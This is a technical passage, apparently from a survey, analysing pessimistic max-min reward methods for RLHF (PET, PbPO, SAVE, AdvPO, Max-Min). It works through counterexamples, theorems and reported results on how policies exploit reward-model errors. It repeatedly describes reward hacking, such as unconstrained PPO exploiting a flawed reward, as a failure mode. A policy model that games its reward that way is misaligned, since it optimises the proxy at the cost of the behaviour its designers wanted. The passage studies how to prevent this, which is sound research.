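$$g=f(\hat\pi,\hat r)-\min_{r\in\mathcal G} f(\hat\pi,r),$$

the amount by which the reward player could still lower the payoff if the policy stayed at $\hat\pi$. The rest of the proof then works with $g$ added to the right side. Since $f(\hat\pi,\hat r)$ is the min-max value, $g$ equals the duality gap plus the shortfall of $\hat\pi$, both measured in PET's own game with policies from $\Pi_n$. To get an estimate of $g$, one can freeze $\hat\pi$ and keep training the reward model against it.

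### A game where the bound fails

Suppose there are four responses, the reference always gives D, and every recorded comparison is between S and D. The reward class has three members, and $r_1$ is the true reward.

| | A | B | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ (true) | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $r_2$ | −1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $r_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both $r_1$ and $r_2$ score S 0.2 higher than D, so they fit any dataset equally well. With enough comparisons, $r_3$ fits worse. If the base model gives the four responses equally often, best-of-64 misses the top-scoring one about once in 100 million tries. The value of $h$ is then 1 for $r_1$, 0.9 for $r_2$ and 1 for $r_3$, plus $\beta$ times the loss in each case. PET picks $r_2$ and answers B, which has a true reward of −1.

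The best-of-64 policy for $r_3$ answers S, which has a true reward of 0.2. This policy belongs to $\Pi_n$, and the data cover it because no reward in the class undervalues S. The reward $r_2$ gives S's lead over D correctly and $r_3$ overstates it, so $C$ is 0 (counting 0/0 as 0). With 10,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem limits the difference between the two policies to 0.17. The actual difference is 1.2, and collecting more comparisons does not change it.

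Solving the same game in the policy-first order gives the right answer, S, because its worst case is 0.2, while A and B each have a worst case of −1. The repaired bound also holds. The duality gap is 0.7 and the shortfall is 1.2, so $g$ is 1.9.

### When PET does find a saddle point

The missing step can be proved if there are finitely many responses, $\hat r$ gives no two of them the same score, and the reward class is convex. A small enough change to $\hat r$ does not change their ranking, so $\hat\pi$ stays the best reply and $h(r)=f(\hat\pi,r)$ for every $r$ close to $\hat r$. Since $\hat r$ minimizes $h$, it is a local minimum of $f(\hat\pi,\cdot)$. This function is convex, and so is the reward class, so the local minimum is also global. Therefore $\hat r$ is the worst reward for $\hat\pi$, and the theorem holds.

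In the game above, allowing averages of $r_1$ and $r_2$ is enough to make S the best reply. The even mixture scores A, B and S at 0, −0.05 and 0.2, which also lowers $h$ to its lowest possible value.

Without convexity, the argument shows only that $\hat r$ can't be improved by small changes, which makes it a local saddle point. Even this is a weak guarantee for a language model, which has so many possible responses that some scores almost coincide, and a tiny change to the reward model can change which one scores highest. Exact ties are a problem in convex classes too, because $h$ has a kink wherever two scores cross, and its minimum may lie on one. The max-min policy may then have to mix the tied responses in particular proportions, and best-of-$n$ sampling need not produce those proportions.

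### What the experiments show

Xu and colleagues tested PET mainly on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. All policies and reward models were Pythia-1b, a 1-billion-parameter language model. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each generated summary with the human one. The base model by itself won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Policy optimization | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, pessimistic reward |
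|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| Best-of-64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| Best-of-128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| PPO without KL penalty | 7.2% | 40.8% |

The last row is the best evidence for robustness. Unconstrained PPO ruins the policy when it trains on the ordinary reward but produces one of the best policies in the study when it trains on the pessimistic one. PET clearly removed errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited.

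PET's advantage over standard practice is much smaller. Ordinary PPO with a KL penalty wins 40.2% of comparisons with human summaries, 0.6 points less than PET with PPO. Averaged over two random seeds, the figures are 40.5% for ordinary PPO and 41.4% for PET. PET wins 57.2% of direct comparisons between the two policies, so there may be a real difference that does not show up in the comparisons with human summaries. Against DPO, PET's direct win rate is 51.2%, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

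The best-of-$n$ rows are harder to interpret. Results with the ordinary reward keep improving as $n$ rises from 16 to 128, so there is no sign of over-optimization for PET to prevent. The pessimistic reward seems to rank ordinary responses better. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that PET also removes most of the reward model's usual bias towards long responses. That could explain part of the gain without a worst-case argument.

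These win rates don't measure how close the policy is to max-min. Xu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned reward model predicts the comparisons as well as the ordinary one, and they take this as support for the claim that it is the most pessimistic reward with a low loss. The result is good evidence that the reward model still fits the data, but other reward models may fit equally well and rate the final policy much lower.

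### From best-of-64 to PPO

The theorem covers best-of-$n$ policies, but the best result comes from PPO, which searches a much larger class. Under best-of-64, no response can become more than 64 times as likely as it is under the base model, so the KL divergence from the base model is at most $\log 64$, or about 4.2. The unpenalized PPO policy has a reported divergence of 114. (This is measured from the reference policy, which is the same model sampled at a lower temperature, so the comparison is rough.)

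The difference matters because the reward model was only trained to be pessimistic about responses that best-of-64 finds. Suppose the base model writes some response once in a million samples and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 5. The response appears in about one in 16,000 sets of 64 candidates, so it adds at most 0.0003 to PET's objective. At $\beta=10$, the value in the experiments, correcting this error would not improve the objective if it raised the average preference loss by even 0.00004. But PPO can learn to give this response every time and get a reward of 5.

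In the experiments, PPO evidently didn't find many such responses, probably because lowering the scores of some bad responses also lowers the scores of similar ones. This depends on how this network generalizes, and it might not hold for a larger policy or a longer run.

Freezing the reward model before PPO runs also means that no later step searches for the worst reward for the deployed policy. Even if PET had found an exact min-max reward for the full policy class, several policies could tie as best responses to it, and without a KL penalty nothing steers PPO to the max-min policy.

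### Questions to ask about a reward-first method

PET's problems suggest what to look for elsewhere:

1. What is the payoff, and does the reward model still have to fit the comparisons?
2. Which order does the objective state, which order does the proof use, and which one does the code approximate?
3. If these differ, does the reward class contain averages of its members, or something that does the same job?
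4. Is the best reply to the final reward unique, and what makes it so?
5. Does the returned policy belong to the class that the theorem covers?
6. Does the reward model get to respond to the returned policy?

Readers can't reliably answer the second question from a method's name, because papers use "min-max" and "minimax" for both orders, and sometimes for a different game.

### Preference-based policy optimization

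Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, describes a method called PbPO as a min-max game between a policy and a reward model in a confidence set. The formulas are in the opposite order. In each episode $k$, the algorithm chooses

$$\pi^k\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R_k}\big[J(\pi;r)-J(\pi^{k-1};r)\big],$$

where $\mathcal R_k$ is the confidence set for the comparisons collected so far. This is the policy-first problem. The practical version replaces the confidence set with a data-fit loss and explicitly makes the policy the first mover. It takes one policy step and then several reward steps, so the code also leans towards the policy-first order, provided that the reward steps are numerous and large enough to keep up.

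PbPO does well on the third question too. Its reward model is a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the payoff is convex in the trainable weights, and enough gradient steps will find the worst reward if one exists. The theory guarantees that one exists by bounding the weights. The practical objective as written has no such bound, so the payoff can fall without limit along any direction that the comparisons don't constrain. LLaMA2-7B, one of the models in the experiments, has 4,096 features, and each episode adds 32 comparisons, so such directions exist for at least the first 127 episodes. During that time, the number and size of the reward steps may determine how pessimistic the method is.

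The data-fit term also gains weight during training because it sums the loss over all comparisons instead of averaging it. At $\beta=0.04$, one of the best settings in the experiments, the weight on the average loss rises from 1.3 after the first episode to 384 after the 300th. The method therefore becomes much less pessimistic as data accumulate.

Jia's theorems bound the *regret*, the total true reward lost over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. For a linear reward with $d$ features, the bound grows roughly like $d\sqrt K$. As in the original max-min theorems, this assumes that each $\pi^k$ is an exact maximizer. If every episode has a shortfall of $e$, the same argument adds $eK$ to the bound, which eventually outgrows the $\sqrt K$ term. The reference policy changes each episode, so a rise in the pessimistic value from one episode to the next isn't evidence of progress.

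The experiments used LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B, with preference labels from GPT-4. Average accuracy on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was 57.6% for LLaMA2-7B, compared with 50.8% for the best competing method, and 72.4% for Qwen2-7B, compared with 67.6%. Jia also tried fitting the reward model in the ordinary way before each round of policy training, which gave significantly worse results. This is evidence that the adversarial reward step helps in practice. However, benchmark accuracy is only an indirect measure of true reward under the preference model, and an even less direct measure of the pessimistic value.

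### A minimax over the reward model's error

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, write down an objective that looks reward-first, for a method called SAVE:

$$\min_{\text{reward}}\ \max_{\text{policy}}\ \big[\text{reward model's loss on the policy's responses}-\beta_\pi\,\mathrm{KL}\big].$$

The payoff here is the reward model's training loss. A solution would be a reward model whose loss is low even on the responses that are hardest for it. Such a reward model could be very useful, but the objective doesn't include the policy's worst-case value, so swapping min and max wouldn't produce a max-min guarantee.

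The reward model also doesn't behave like the adversary in the reward–policy game. SAVE gives it a second output, an estimate of the average score for the prompt. Responses that score above this estimate count as good, those below count as bad, and the loss pushes the two groups apart. This stage doesn't use the recorded comparisons. If the reward model mistakenly scores a bad response above the estimate, the response counts as good, and a gradient step on the scores raises the good group's total, whereas a pessimistic reward model would lower it.

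Nor does SAVE train the policy to maximize the loss. The policy maximizes its expected reward as usual, and Wang and colleagues prove that this also increases the payoff, under three conditions:

- the policy step increases the reward model's average squared error;
- the reward model's loss rises at least in proportion to that error;
- the change in the KL term doesn't cancel the increase.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from these three assumptions, so the proof gives little evidence about whether they hold. The second is doubtful when the reward model is confidently wrong, because the reward model itself grades the responses. Even when all three hold, the two directions agree only in part. A policy that has stopped improving its reward may still be able to increase the reward model's loss, so SAVE may settle at a point that doesn't solve the stated problem.

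The method's actual aim is a more accurate reward model, and the results fit that aim. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% with a 4-billion-parameter policy. It rose only to 76.5% when that policy was frozen, so much of the gain depends on the policy changing during training. A new policy trained with the finished reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for one trained with the original reward model. The reward model was frozen while this new policy trained, as in PET's last step, so the policy's worst case under other rewards that fit the preference data is unknown.

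## Solving the reward step exactly for each policy

Computing the worst reward exactly for each policy, the opposite of PET's approach, fits the max-min guarantee much better. Training then maximizes a single function of the policy, the pessimistic value $P(\pi)$, rather than involving two players. Every reward step also gives the current value of $P(\pi)$.

### The pessimistic value is concave

Take two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the average $\bar\pi=\alpha\pi_1+(1-\alpha)\pi_2$. Let $r$ be a worst reward for $\bar\pi$. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so

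$$P(\bar\pi)=\alpha\big[J(\pi_1;r)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r)\big]+(1-\alpha)\big[J(\pi_2;r)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r)\big]\ \ge\ \alpha P(\pi_1)+(1-\alpha)P(\pi_2).$$

The inequality holds because $r$ may not be the worst reward for $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ separately. So $P$ is concave, and over unrestricted policies every local maximum is a global one. $P$ stays concave if we subtract a KL penalty or replace the confidence set with a data-fit loss.

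The argument holds even if the reward class is not convex and the duality gap is not zero. For example, the three-response game has no saddle point when averages of $r_1$ and $r_2$ are excluded. Suppose the policy takes small gradient steps on its probabilities, always against the exact worst reward. When it gives A more often than B, the worst reward is $r_2$, and the step moves it towards B. When it gives B more often, the worst reward is $r_1$, and the step moves it back towards A. These steps nearly cancel, but both rewards score S at 0.2, so the probability of S rises a little in every round. With a step size of 0.05, the policy ends up answering S about 96% of the time, a shortfall of about 0.05. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to the step size.

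A restricted policy class can still create bad local maxima. Suppose the policy has one adjustable weight, which moves it from an even mixture of A and B, through "always A", to "always S". The pessimistic value along this path starts at 0, falls to −1 and then rises to 0.2. A run that starts at the even mixture stays there, with a shortfall of 0.2, even though it uses the exact worst reward at every step.

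### Kinks where worst rewards tie

The maximum of $P$ often lies on a kink, where two or more rewards tie as the worst. In the quartic game with the added $0.2x^3$, ascent on the exact worst-case payoff approaches the max-min policy, where gradient descent–ascent could not converge. At that policy, the rewards $x=0.86$ and $x=-1.26$ tie as the worst. The payoff's slope in $y$ equals $x$, so these two rewards push the policy in opposite directions.

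The policy gradient therefore doesn't shrink as the run approaches the solution, so its size is a poor stopping test. A better test is whether some weighted average of the tied rewards' gradients is zero. In this example the weights are about 59% and 41%.

Even in the limit of very fast updates, a reward model can stay in a local minimum and cause the wide cycles described earlier. An exact reward step finds the global minimum, so it switches as soon as another minimum becomes lower. The policy then moves back and forth over a distance comparable to its step size.

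### Gradient ascent with an approximate reward oracle

Jin and colleagues analyze this procedure for an inner problem that is solved only approximately. In their version the minimizer moves first, so the signs below are reversed. Let $m(\theta)=\min_w f(\theta,w)$ be the worst-case payoff. Each round has two steps:

1. An *oracle* returns reward weights $w_t$ with $f(\theta_t,w_t)\le m(\theta_t)+\varepsilon$.
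2. The policy takes a gradient step, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+s\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta_t,w_t)$.

After the last round, the procedure returns one of the policies it has visited, chosen uniformly at random. By Danskin's theorem, the policy gradient can ignore the reward's reaction when $\varepsilon=0$. When $\varepsilon$ is positive, $w_t$ may be far from the true worst weights, and its gradient may look quite different. It is still useful, because if the gradient of $f$ changes at a rate of at most $\ell$, then for every other policy $\theta'$

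$$m(\theta')\ \le\ f(\theta',w_t)\ \le\ m(\theta_t)+\varepsilon+\nabla_\theta f(\theta_t,w_t)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta_t)+\tfrac{\ell}{2}\|\theta'-\theta_t\|^2.$$

The gradient thus gives an upper bound on how good any other policy can be, and the oracle's error raises that bound by only $\varepsilon$.

This inequality also implies that $m$ is *weakly concave*, meaning that it becomes concave once we subtract the parabola $\frac{\ell}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. Its kinks can point upwards, like a ridge, but not downwards. To measure progress on a function with kinks, Jin and colleagues use the *Moreau envelope*, which in this orientation is

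$$\hat m(\theta)=\max_{\theta'}\big[m(\theta')-\ell\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\big].$$

The envelope gives the best value reachable from $\theta$, with a penalty for the distance moved. It is smooth even where $m$ isn't. If its gradient at $\theta$ has length $\kappa$, then $m$ is stationary to within $\kappa$ (in the averaged sense that applies at kinks) at some point a distance $\kappa/(2\ell)$ from $\theta$.

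Suppose the payoff's slope is at most $K$ and $\hat m$ starts $\Delta$ below the maximum of $m$. With the best constant in the step size, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, their theorem becomes

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\hat m(\bar\theta)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{4K\sqrt{\ell\Delta}}{\sqrt{T+1}}+4\ell\varepsilon .$$

The first term falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Since the left side is a squared length, halving the gradient length takes 16 times as many rounds. The second term doesn't fall with more rounds. With $\ell=K=\Delta=1$ and the error split equally between the two terms, reaching a gradient length of 0.1 takes about 640,000 rounds and an oracle accurate to 0.00125.

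This guarantees near-stationarity, not global optimality. If $m$ is concave in the variables that training adjusts, near-stationarity is enough, because a slope of at most $\kappa$ at $\hat\theta$ limits the shortfall there to $\kappa$ times the distance to the max-min policy. But $m$ is generally not concave in a network's weights. Suppose a softmax policy in the three-response game gives S with probability 0.001 and splits the rest equally between A and B. An average of the two tied gradients has length about 0.00025, small enough to pass almost any stationarity test, but the shortfall is about 0.2.

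For a neural reward model, the oracle is the harder requirement to meet because it must come within $\varepsilon$ of the *global* minimum in every round. Two methods meet this requirement by choosing a reward class for which the minimum has a formula.

### A confidence region on the last layer

Zhang and colleagues keep the reward model's lower layers fixed and let the adversary change only the last one. Their method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), dates from 2024. Let $\psi(y)$ be the last-layer representation of response $y$ and $\hat v$ the fitted weights, so that the score is $\hat v^{\top}\psi(y)$. The adversary may choose any $v$ with

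$$(v-\hat v)^{\top}M(v-\hat v)\le b^2,\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{y\ \text{in the data}}\psi(y)\psi(y)^{\top}.$$

The region is narrow in directions where the data contain large representations and wide elsewhere. Let $g$ be the policy's average representation minus that of the reference responses. Minimizing $v^{\top}g$ over an ellipsoid is a textbook problem, and the solution gives

$$P(\pi)=\hat v^{\top}g-b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g},\qquad v_{\rm worst}=\hat v-\frac{b\,M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}}.$$

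The policy then trains on the score under $v_{\rm worst}$, with the usual KL penalty. This is the same form that Zhu and colleagues derived for linear rewards, applied to a language model's learned representation. It takes little compute because $M^{-1}$ can be computed in advance.

Earlier methods lowered each response's score by its own uncertainty, often measured as the disagreement among several reward models. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic. Suppose two responses have representations $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with $M=I$, $b=1$ and a reference average of zero. Penalizing each response separately lowers both scores by 1.41. For a policy that mixes them evenly, $g=(1,0)$ and AdvPO's penalty is only 1, because any error in the reward function's second coordinate raises one response's score and lowers the other's by the same amount.

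The formula fails at $g=0$, where every $v$ in the region is equally bad. Training can start at $g=0$ because Zhang and colleagues allow reference responses sampled from the initial model. The estimate of $g$ is then only sampling noise, which determines the direction of the first penalties. If $b$ is so large that $v=0$ lies in the region, no policy can have a positive pessimistic value, and the reference is already optimal.

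The reward step is exact only for this restricted adversary, which can change just the reward model's last layer. Zhang and colleagues describe the minimum over all the weights as intractable. They justify the last-layer region with a theorem about infinitely wide networks, but leave out a constant error term. A reward model with different lower layers might fit the comparisons equally well and rate the policy lower.

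The matrix $M$ also adds up the representations themselves, whereas comparisons only give information about the differences between them. If the two responses in every comparison share a large component, that direction counts as well covered under $M$ even though the data contain no information about it. The region can then be too narrow in that direction unless $b$ is large enough to compensate.

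### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a given proxy reward instead of a set of comparisons. They assume the true reward has a known correlation with the proxy on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan defined such proxies and also proposed the baseline, *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO).

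A policy's *occupancy* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy, so the concavity argument carries over from probabilities to occupancies. Let $R_{\rm p}$ be the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The adversary may choose any reward $R$ with

$$\mathbb E_{\rm ref}[R]=0,\qquad \mathbb E_{\rm ref}[R^2]=1,\qquad \mathbb E_{\rm ref}[R\,R_{\rm p}]=\rho .$$

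Fixing the mean and variance doesn't affect which policy is best, because other values only shift and rescale every worst case.

To find the worst reward, write $R=\rho R_{\rm p}+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,N$, where $N$ has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy. Let $\omega=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\rm ref}$ be the occupancy ratio and $p=\mathbb E_\pi[R_{\rm p}]$ the policy's proxy return. The ratio splits in a similar way, into $1+pR_{\rm p}$ and a remainder $\omega'$ that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy's return is then

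$$\mathbb E_{\rm ref}[\omega R]=\rho p+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathbb E_{\rm ref}[\omega'N].$$

The adversary makes this as low as possible by pointing $N$ directly against $\omega'$. The size of $\omega'$ is $\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$, where $\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\rm ref}[(\omega-1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancies. So the whole max-min problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \ \rho\,p-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}.$$

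The variance constraint makes the reward set a sphere. Although a sphere isn't convex, every local minimum of a linear function on it is global.

Suppose the reference gives four responses equally often and the proxy scores them 1, 1, −1 and −1, with $\rho=0.6$. A policy that always gives the first response has $p=1$ and $\chi^2=3$, so its worst case is $0.6-0.8\sqrt2\approx-0.53$. A policy that gives the first two equally often has $p=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, so the penalty is zero and the worst case is 0.6. The correlation determines the average true reward of the first two responses, but not the true reward of each one.

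ORPO maximizes the return under a rescaled proxy minus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so it penalizes every departure from the reference, including one that only follows the proxy. In the example, this objective gives the even split a value of 0.2.

If the true reward lies in the set, the formula is a lower bound on how much the policy improves on the reference, in standard deviations of the true reward. The bound still holds when the true correlation is higher than $\rho$, provided that $p$ isn't negative, but it can fail when the correlation is lower. Liu, Sun and Zheng concede that there is no principled way to choose $\rho$. They trained with values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case return, but this gives little information about the actual correlation.

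### The linear variant

An adversary that can choose any function on a sphere may produce absurd rewards. The second method, Linear Max-Min, restricts the adversary to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with non-negative weights. In a traffic task, for example, the features are velocity, acceleration and the distance between cars. The weights the adversary chooses also show which feature the policy is most vulnerable to.

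The worst weights no longer have a complete closed form. The algorithm first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have unit size under the reference policy. A numerical solver then finds multipliers for the three constraints, and each weight has a closed form given those multipliers.

The transformation changes the problem slightly. The original constraint requires the feature weights to be non-negative, but the algorithm instead requires the transformed weights to be non-negative, which is a different condition unless the features were already uncorrelated. Even with perfect estimates, the algorithm may therefore not find the worst reward in the stated class.

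### Results in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested both methods on tasks where the proxy is known to mislead:

- Traffic: automated cars merge onto a highway, and the proxy rewards speed instead of short commutes.
- Pandemic: the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy ignores political cost.
- Glucose: the policy doses insulin, and the proxy counts the patient's expenses instead of health risk.
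- Tomato: the policy waters plants on a grid, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- RLHF: the policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, the proxy a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the true reward.

ORPO* in the table is ORPO with more training for its *discriminator*, the network that estimates the occupancy ratio. In the original ORPO, the discriminator's loss in Traffic stayed near 1.4, the value random guessing gives.

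| Worst-case return | $\rho$ | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-Min | Linear Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| RLHF | 0.4 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Max-Min has the best worst-case performance everywhere except in Tomato, often by a very large factor. True returns are more mixed. ORPO does better than Max-Min in Traffic (16.9 against 12.7), Tomato (6.3 against 4.6) and RLHF (8.3 against 5.4). But Pandemic is the clearest case of a robust method preventing reward hacking, since ORPO ends below the reference policy there, at −1.0, while Max-Min reaches 1.25 and Linear Max-Min 3.65.

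The table also shows that Max-Min did not find the max-min policy. Every reward in the set has mean 0 under the reference policy, so the reference policy's worst-case return is exactly 0, and every trained policy's is lower. The policy class can't be the reason in Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, because training started from the reference policy's weights. In Traffic, Max-Min's worst-case return is 268 standard deviations below the reference policy's, and so at least that far below the max-min policy's, although the measured true return rose by 12.7.

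Another comparison gives the same answer. Liu, Sun and Zheng took Traffic policies trained with different values of $\rho$ and evaluated each at several correlations:

| Trained with | Worst case at $\rho=0.3$ | at $\rho=0.5$ | at $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho=0.3$ | −268 | −82 | −22 |
| $\rho=0.5$ | −19,500 | −6,168 | −1,350 |
| $\rho=0.9$ | −95,100 | −27,300 | −9,330 |

The policy trained for $\rho=0.3$ has the best value in all three columns, and at $\rho=0.9$ it beats the policy trained for 0.9 by more than 9,000. If each run had found its max-min policy, the policy trained for each correlation would have the best value in that correlation's column.

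Linear Max-Min does better by its own standard, which is the return under the worst weights on the proxy's features. That return is 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic, so the method guarantees an improvement over the reference for any such weights. But the true rewards in both tasks use a feature that the proxy lacks. Under the worst weights on the true reward's features, the return drops to −0.12 in Traffic and −0.17 in Pandemic.

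### What the convergence arguments cover

For Linear Max-Min, Liu, Sun and Zheng rely on the oracle theorem of Jin and colleagues. They argue that the worst reward has a global closed-form solution in the *tabular* setting, where the policy and its occupancy are tables of numbers, and conclude that the method converges to an approximately stationary policy. The experiments use neural policies, which the theorem allows as long as the payoff is smooth in the weights. The tabular setting matters because it gives exact occupancies, and therefore an exact reward step. In Traffic and Pandemic, a discriminator estimates the occupancy ratio, and nobody has shown how large the resulting $\varepsilon$ is. The policy updates are also PPO steps, which the theorem doesn't cover.

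A separate theorem bounds the discriminator's average error by a constant factor times $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, if the true ratio lies between two positive constants. The factor depends heavily on those two constants. A worst case of −268 at $\rho=0.3$ implies a $\chi^2$ of about 80,000, meaning the policy's state–action pairs are on average about 80,000 times as frequent as under the reference. The factor is then above 10 billion, so the theorem gives no useful accuracy here.

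For the general Max-Min method, the paper relies on a different result about maximizing smooth functions of the occupancy. This result also guarantees only stationarity, and it is doubtful that its smoothness condition holds here. Liu, Sun and Zheng check the condition with the multipliers held fixed, but the multipliers depend on the policy. The actual objective has a kink at the reference policy, where $\chi^2-p^2=0$ and the gradient formula divides by zero. Training starts there in three of the five environments. Jin and colleagues' theorem would fit better because it allows such kinks.

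Neither method has a closed form for a neural reward class. Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that such a class would require a return to alternating training.

### State–action pairs that the reference never visits

All three constraints on the reward are averages over the reference policy's visits. If the reference policy never takes some action in some state, the constraints don't restrict the reward there, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. A policy that visits that state-action pair even once in a million steps then has a pessimistic value of minus infinity. Most neural policies give every action nonzero probability, so the objective may not distinguish between them.

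Rare pairs cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time on a pair that the reference visits once in 100 million steps. This adds $0.01^2/10^{-8}=10{,}000$ to $\chi^2$ and raises the penalty to around 100. Rare pairs probably also cause the enormous negative values in Traffic and Pandemic.

To keep the comparison meaningful, Liu, Sun and Zheng leave unvisited pairs out of the reported worst case and separately list the share of time each policy spends on them. A pair counts as unvisited if the discriminator's output diverges. In Traffic, the share is 0.04% for ORPO, 0.02% for ORPO* and zero for both robust methods. No pair met this test in Pandemic or Glucose, but they note that the discriminator may have failed to detect unvisited pairs there.

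The grid in Tomato is small enough to count visits directly. Max-Min spends about a third as much time on unvisited pairs as ORPO*, but its worst case on the remaining pairs is lower. Max-Min is therefore more robust only if the lowest reward an unvisited pair could have is below about −13,500 standard deviations.

A language model gives every response a positive probability, so the ratio is always finite, but it can be extremely large for long responses. The RLHF result for Max-Min implies a $\chi^2$ of only 0.93, and its proxy return of 0.84 requires at least 0.71. The estimate uses eight answers per prompt, which can easily miss a rare response with a very large ratio, so the true worst case may be well below −0.10.

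## Measuring how far the trained policy falls short of the max-min policy

Neural reward classes have no formula for the worst reward, so the reward model $\hat r$ at the end of training may not be the worst one for the final policy $\hat\pi$. Their payoff $f(\hat\pi,\hat r)$ therefore doesn't determine the pessimistic value of $\hat\pi$ or the highest pessimistic value that any policy could reach, and both have to be estimated separately.

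### What each error costs

The *inner error* measures how far $\hat r$ is from being the worst reward for $\hat\pi$. The *outer error* measures how far $\hat\pi$ is from the best pessimistic value, so it equals the shortfall $e$:

$$\text{inner error}=f(\hat\pi,\hat r)-P(\hat\pi),\qquad \text{outer error}=P(\pi_{\rm mm})-P(\hat\pi).$$

If there is only an outer error, the reported payoff equals $P(\hat\pi)$ and is a valid lower bound on the policy's true improvement over the reference whenever the true reward is in the confidence set. For instance, in the three-response game, a policy that gives A and B equally often has a payoff of 0 under both $r_1$ and $r_2$. The reported payoff of 0 is correct, and the only loss is the 0.2 that the policy could have had by answering S.

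An inner error makes the reported bound too high. If the run returns "always A" together with $r_1$, it reports a payoff of 1. But $r_2$ also fits the comparisons, and if $r_2$ is the true reward, the policy's payoff is −1. For someone deciding whether to use the policy, an inner error is more serious than an outer one. It can also cause an outer error, because a policy trained against the wrong reward follows the wrong gradient.

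When a run uses a data-fit loss instead of a hard constraint, its payoff includes $\beta L(r)$, so the lowest payoff doesn't directly bound the reward. Let $L_{\min}$ be the lowest loss in the reward class. If the true reward lies in the confidence set, its loss is at most $L_{\min}+\zeta$, so subtracting $\beta(L_{\min}+\zeta)$ from the lowest payoff gives a valid bound.

### What a policy-first local solution is worth

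Suppose that training reached a local maximin point $(\pi^*,w^*)$, the local solution of the policy-first game. With the players swapped, the small-ball condition that Jin and colleagues give for local minimax points concerns the function

$$m_\varepsilon(\pi)=\min_{\|w-w^*\|\le\varepsilon} f(\pi,w),$$

and implies that $\pi^*$ is a local maximum of $m_\varepsilon$ for every small enough $\varepsilon$. If the policy can choose any probabilities, $m_\varepsilon$ is concave for the same reason that $P$ is, so the local maximum is global. The policy $\pi^*$ is therefore exactly the max-min policy of a smaller game, in which the reward model has to stay within $\varepsilon$ of $w^*$.

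The guarantee then holds with $e=0$ if some weights in this ball give the true reward, up to a constant. The statistical theorems show only that the true reward is somewhere in the confidence set, which may extend far beyond the ball.

The ball need not be tiny, though. With unrestricted policies, $\pi^*$ is also a best reply to $w^*$, so for any radius at which $w^*$ is still the worst reward in the ball,

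$$m_\varepsilon(\pi)\ \le\ f(\pi,w^*)\ \le\ f(\pi^*,w^*)\ =\ m_\varepsilon(\pi^*).$$

The reading therefore holds only as far as the nearest weights that give $\pi^*$ a lower payoff. A search for such weights gives an upper bound on that distance, because it may miss closer ones.

An example with two wells shows how much can lie outside. The policy answers A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the reference always answers B, and nobody has compared A with anything. The reward model has one weight $x$, which determines A's lead over B, and the payoff is

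$$f(p,x)=s\,p\,\big(1+18x^2-16x^3+3x^4\big),\qquad s>0.$$

The payoff of "always A" has a shallow well at $x=0$ with value $s$, a hill at $x=1$ with value $6s$, and a deep well at $x=3$ with value $-26s$. A run that starts near the shallow well settles at $p=1$, $x=0$, which is a local saddle. The payoff first drops below $s$ at $x=1.61$, so "always A" is exactly max-min against all rewards with $|x|$ up to 1.61. Its pessimistic value over the whole class is $-26s$. The max-min policy always answers B and has value 0, so "always A" falls short of it by $26s$.

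Multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies the shortfall by 100. It doesn't change the sign of any curvature or the radius of the ball, so the result of any second-order test stays the same. The only general upper bound on the shortfall is the range of the rewards, which is known before training starts.

### A certificate for the shortfall

A pair of networks does give a global upper bound on the shortfall if we can solve one optimization problem for each player. For any reward $\hat r$ in the confidence set,

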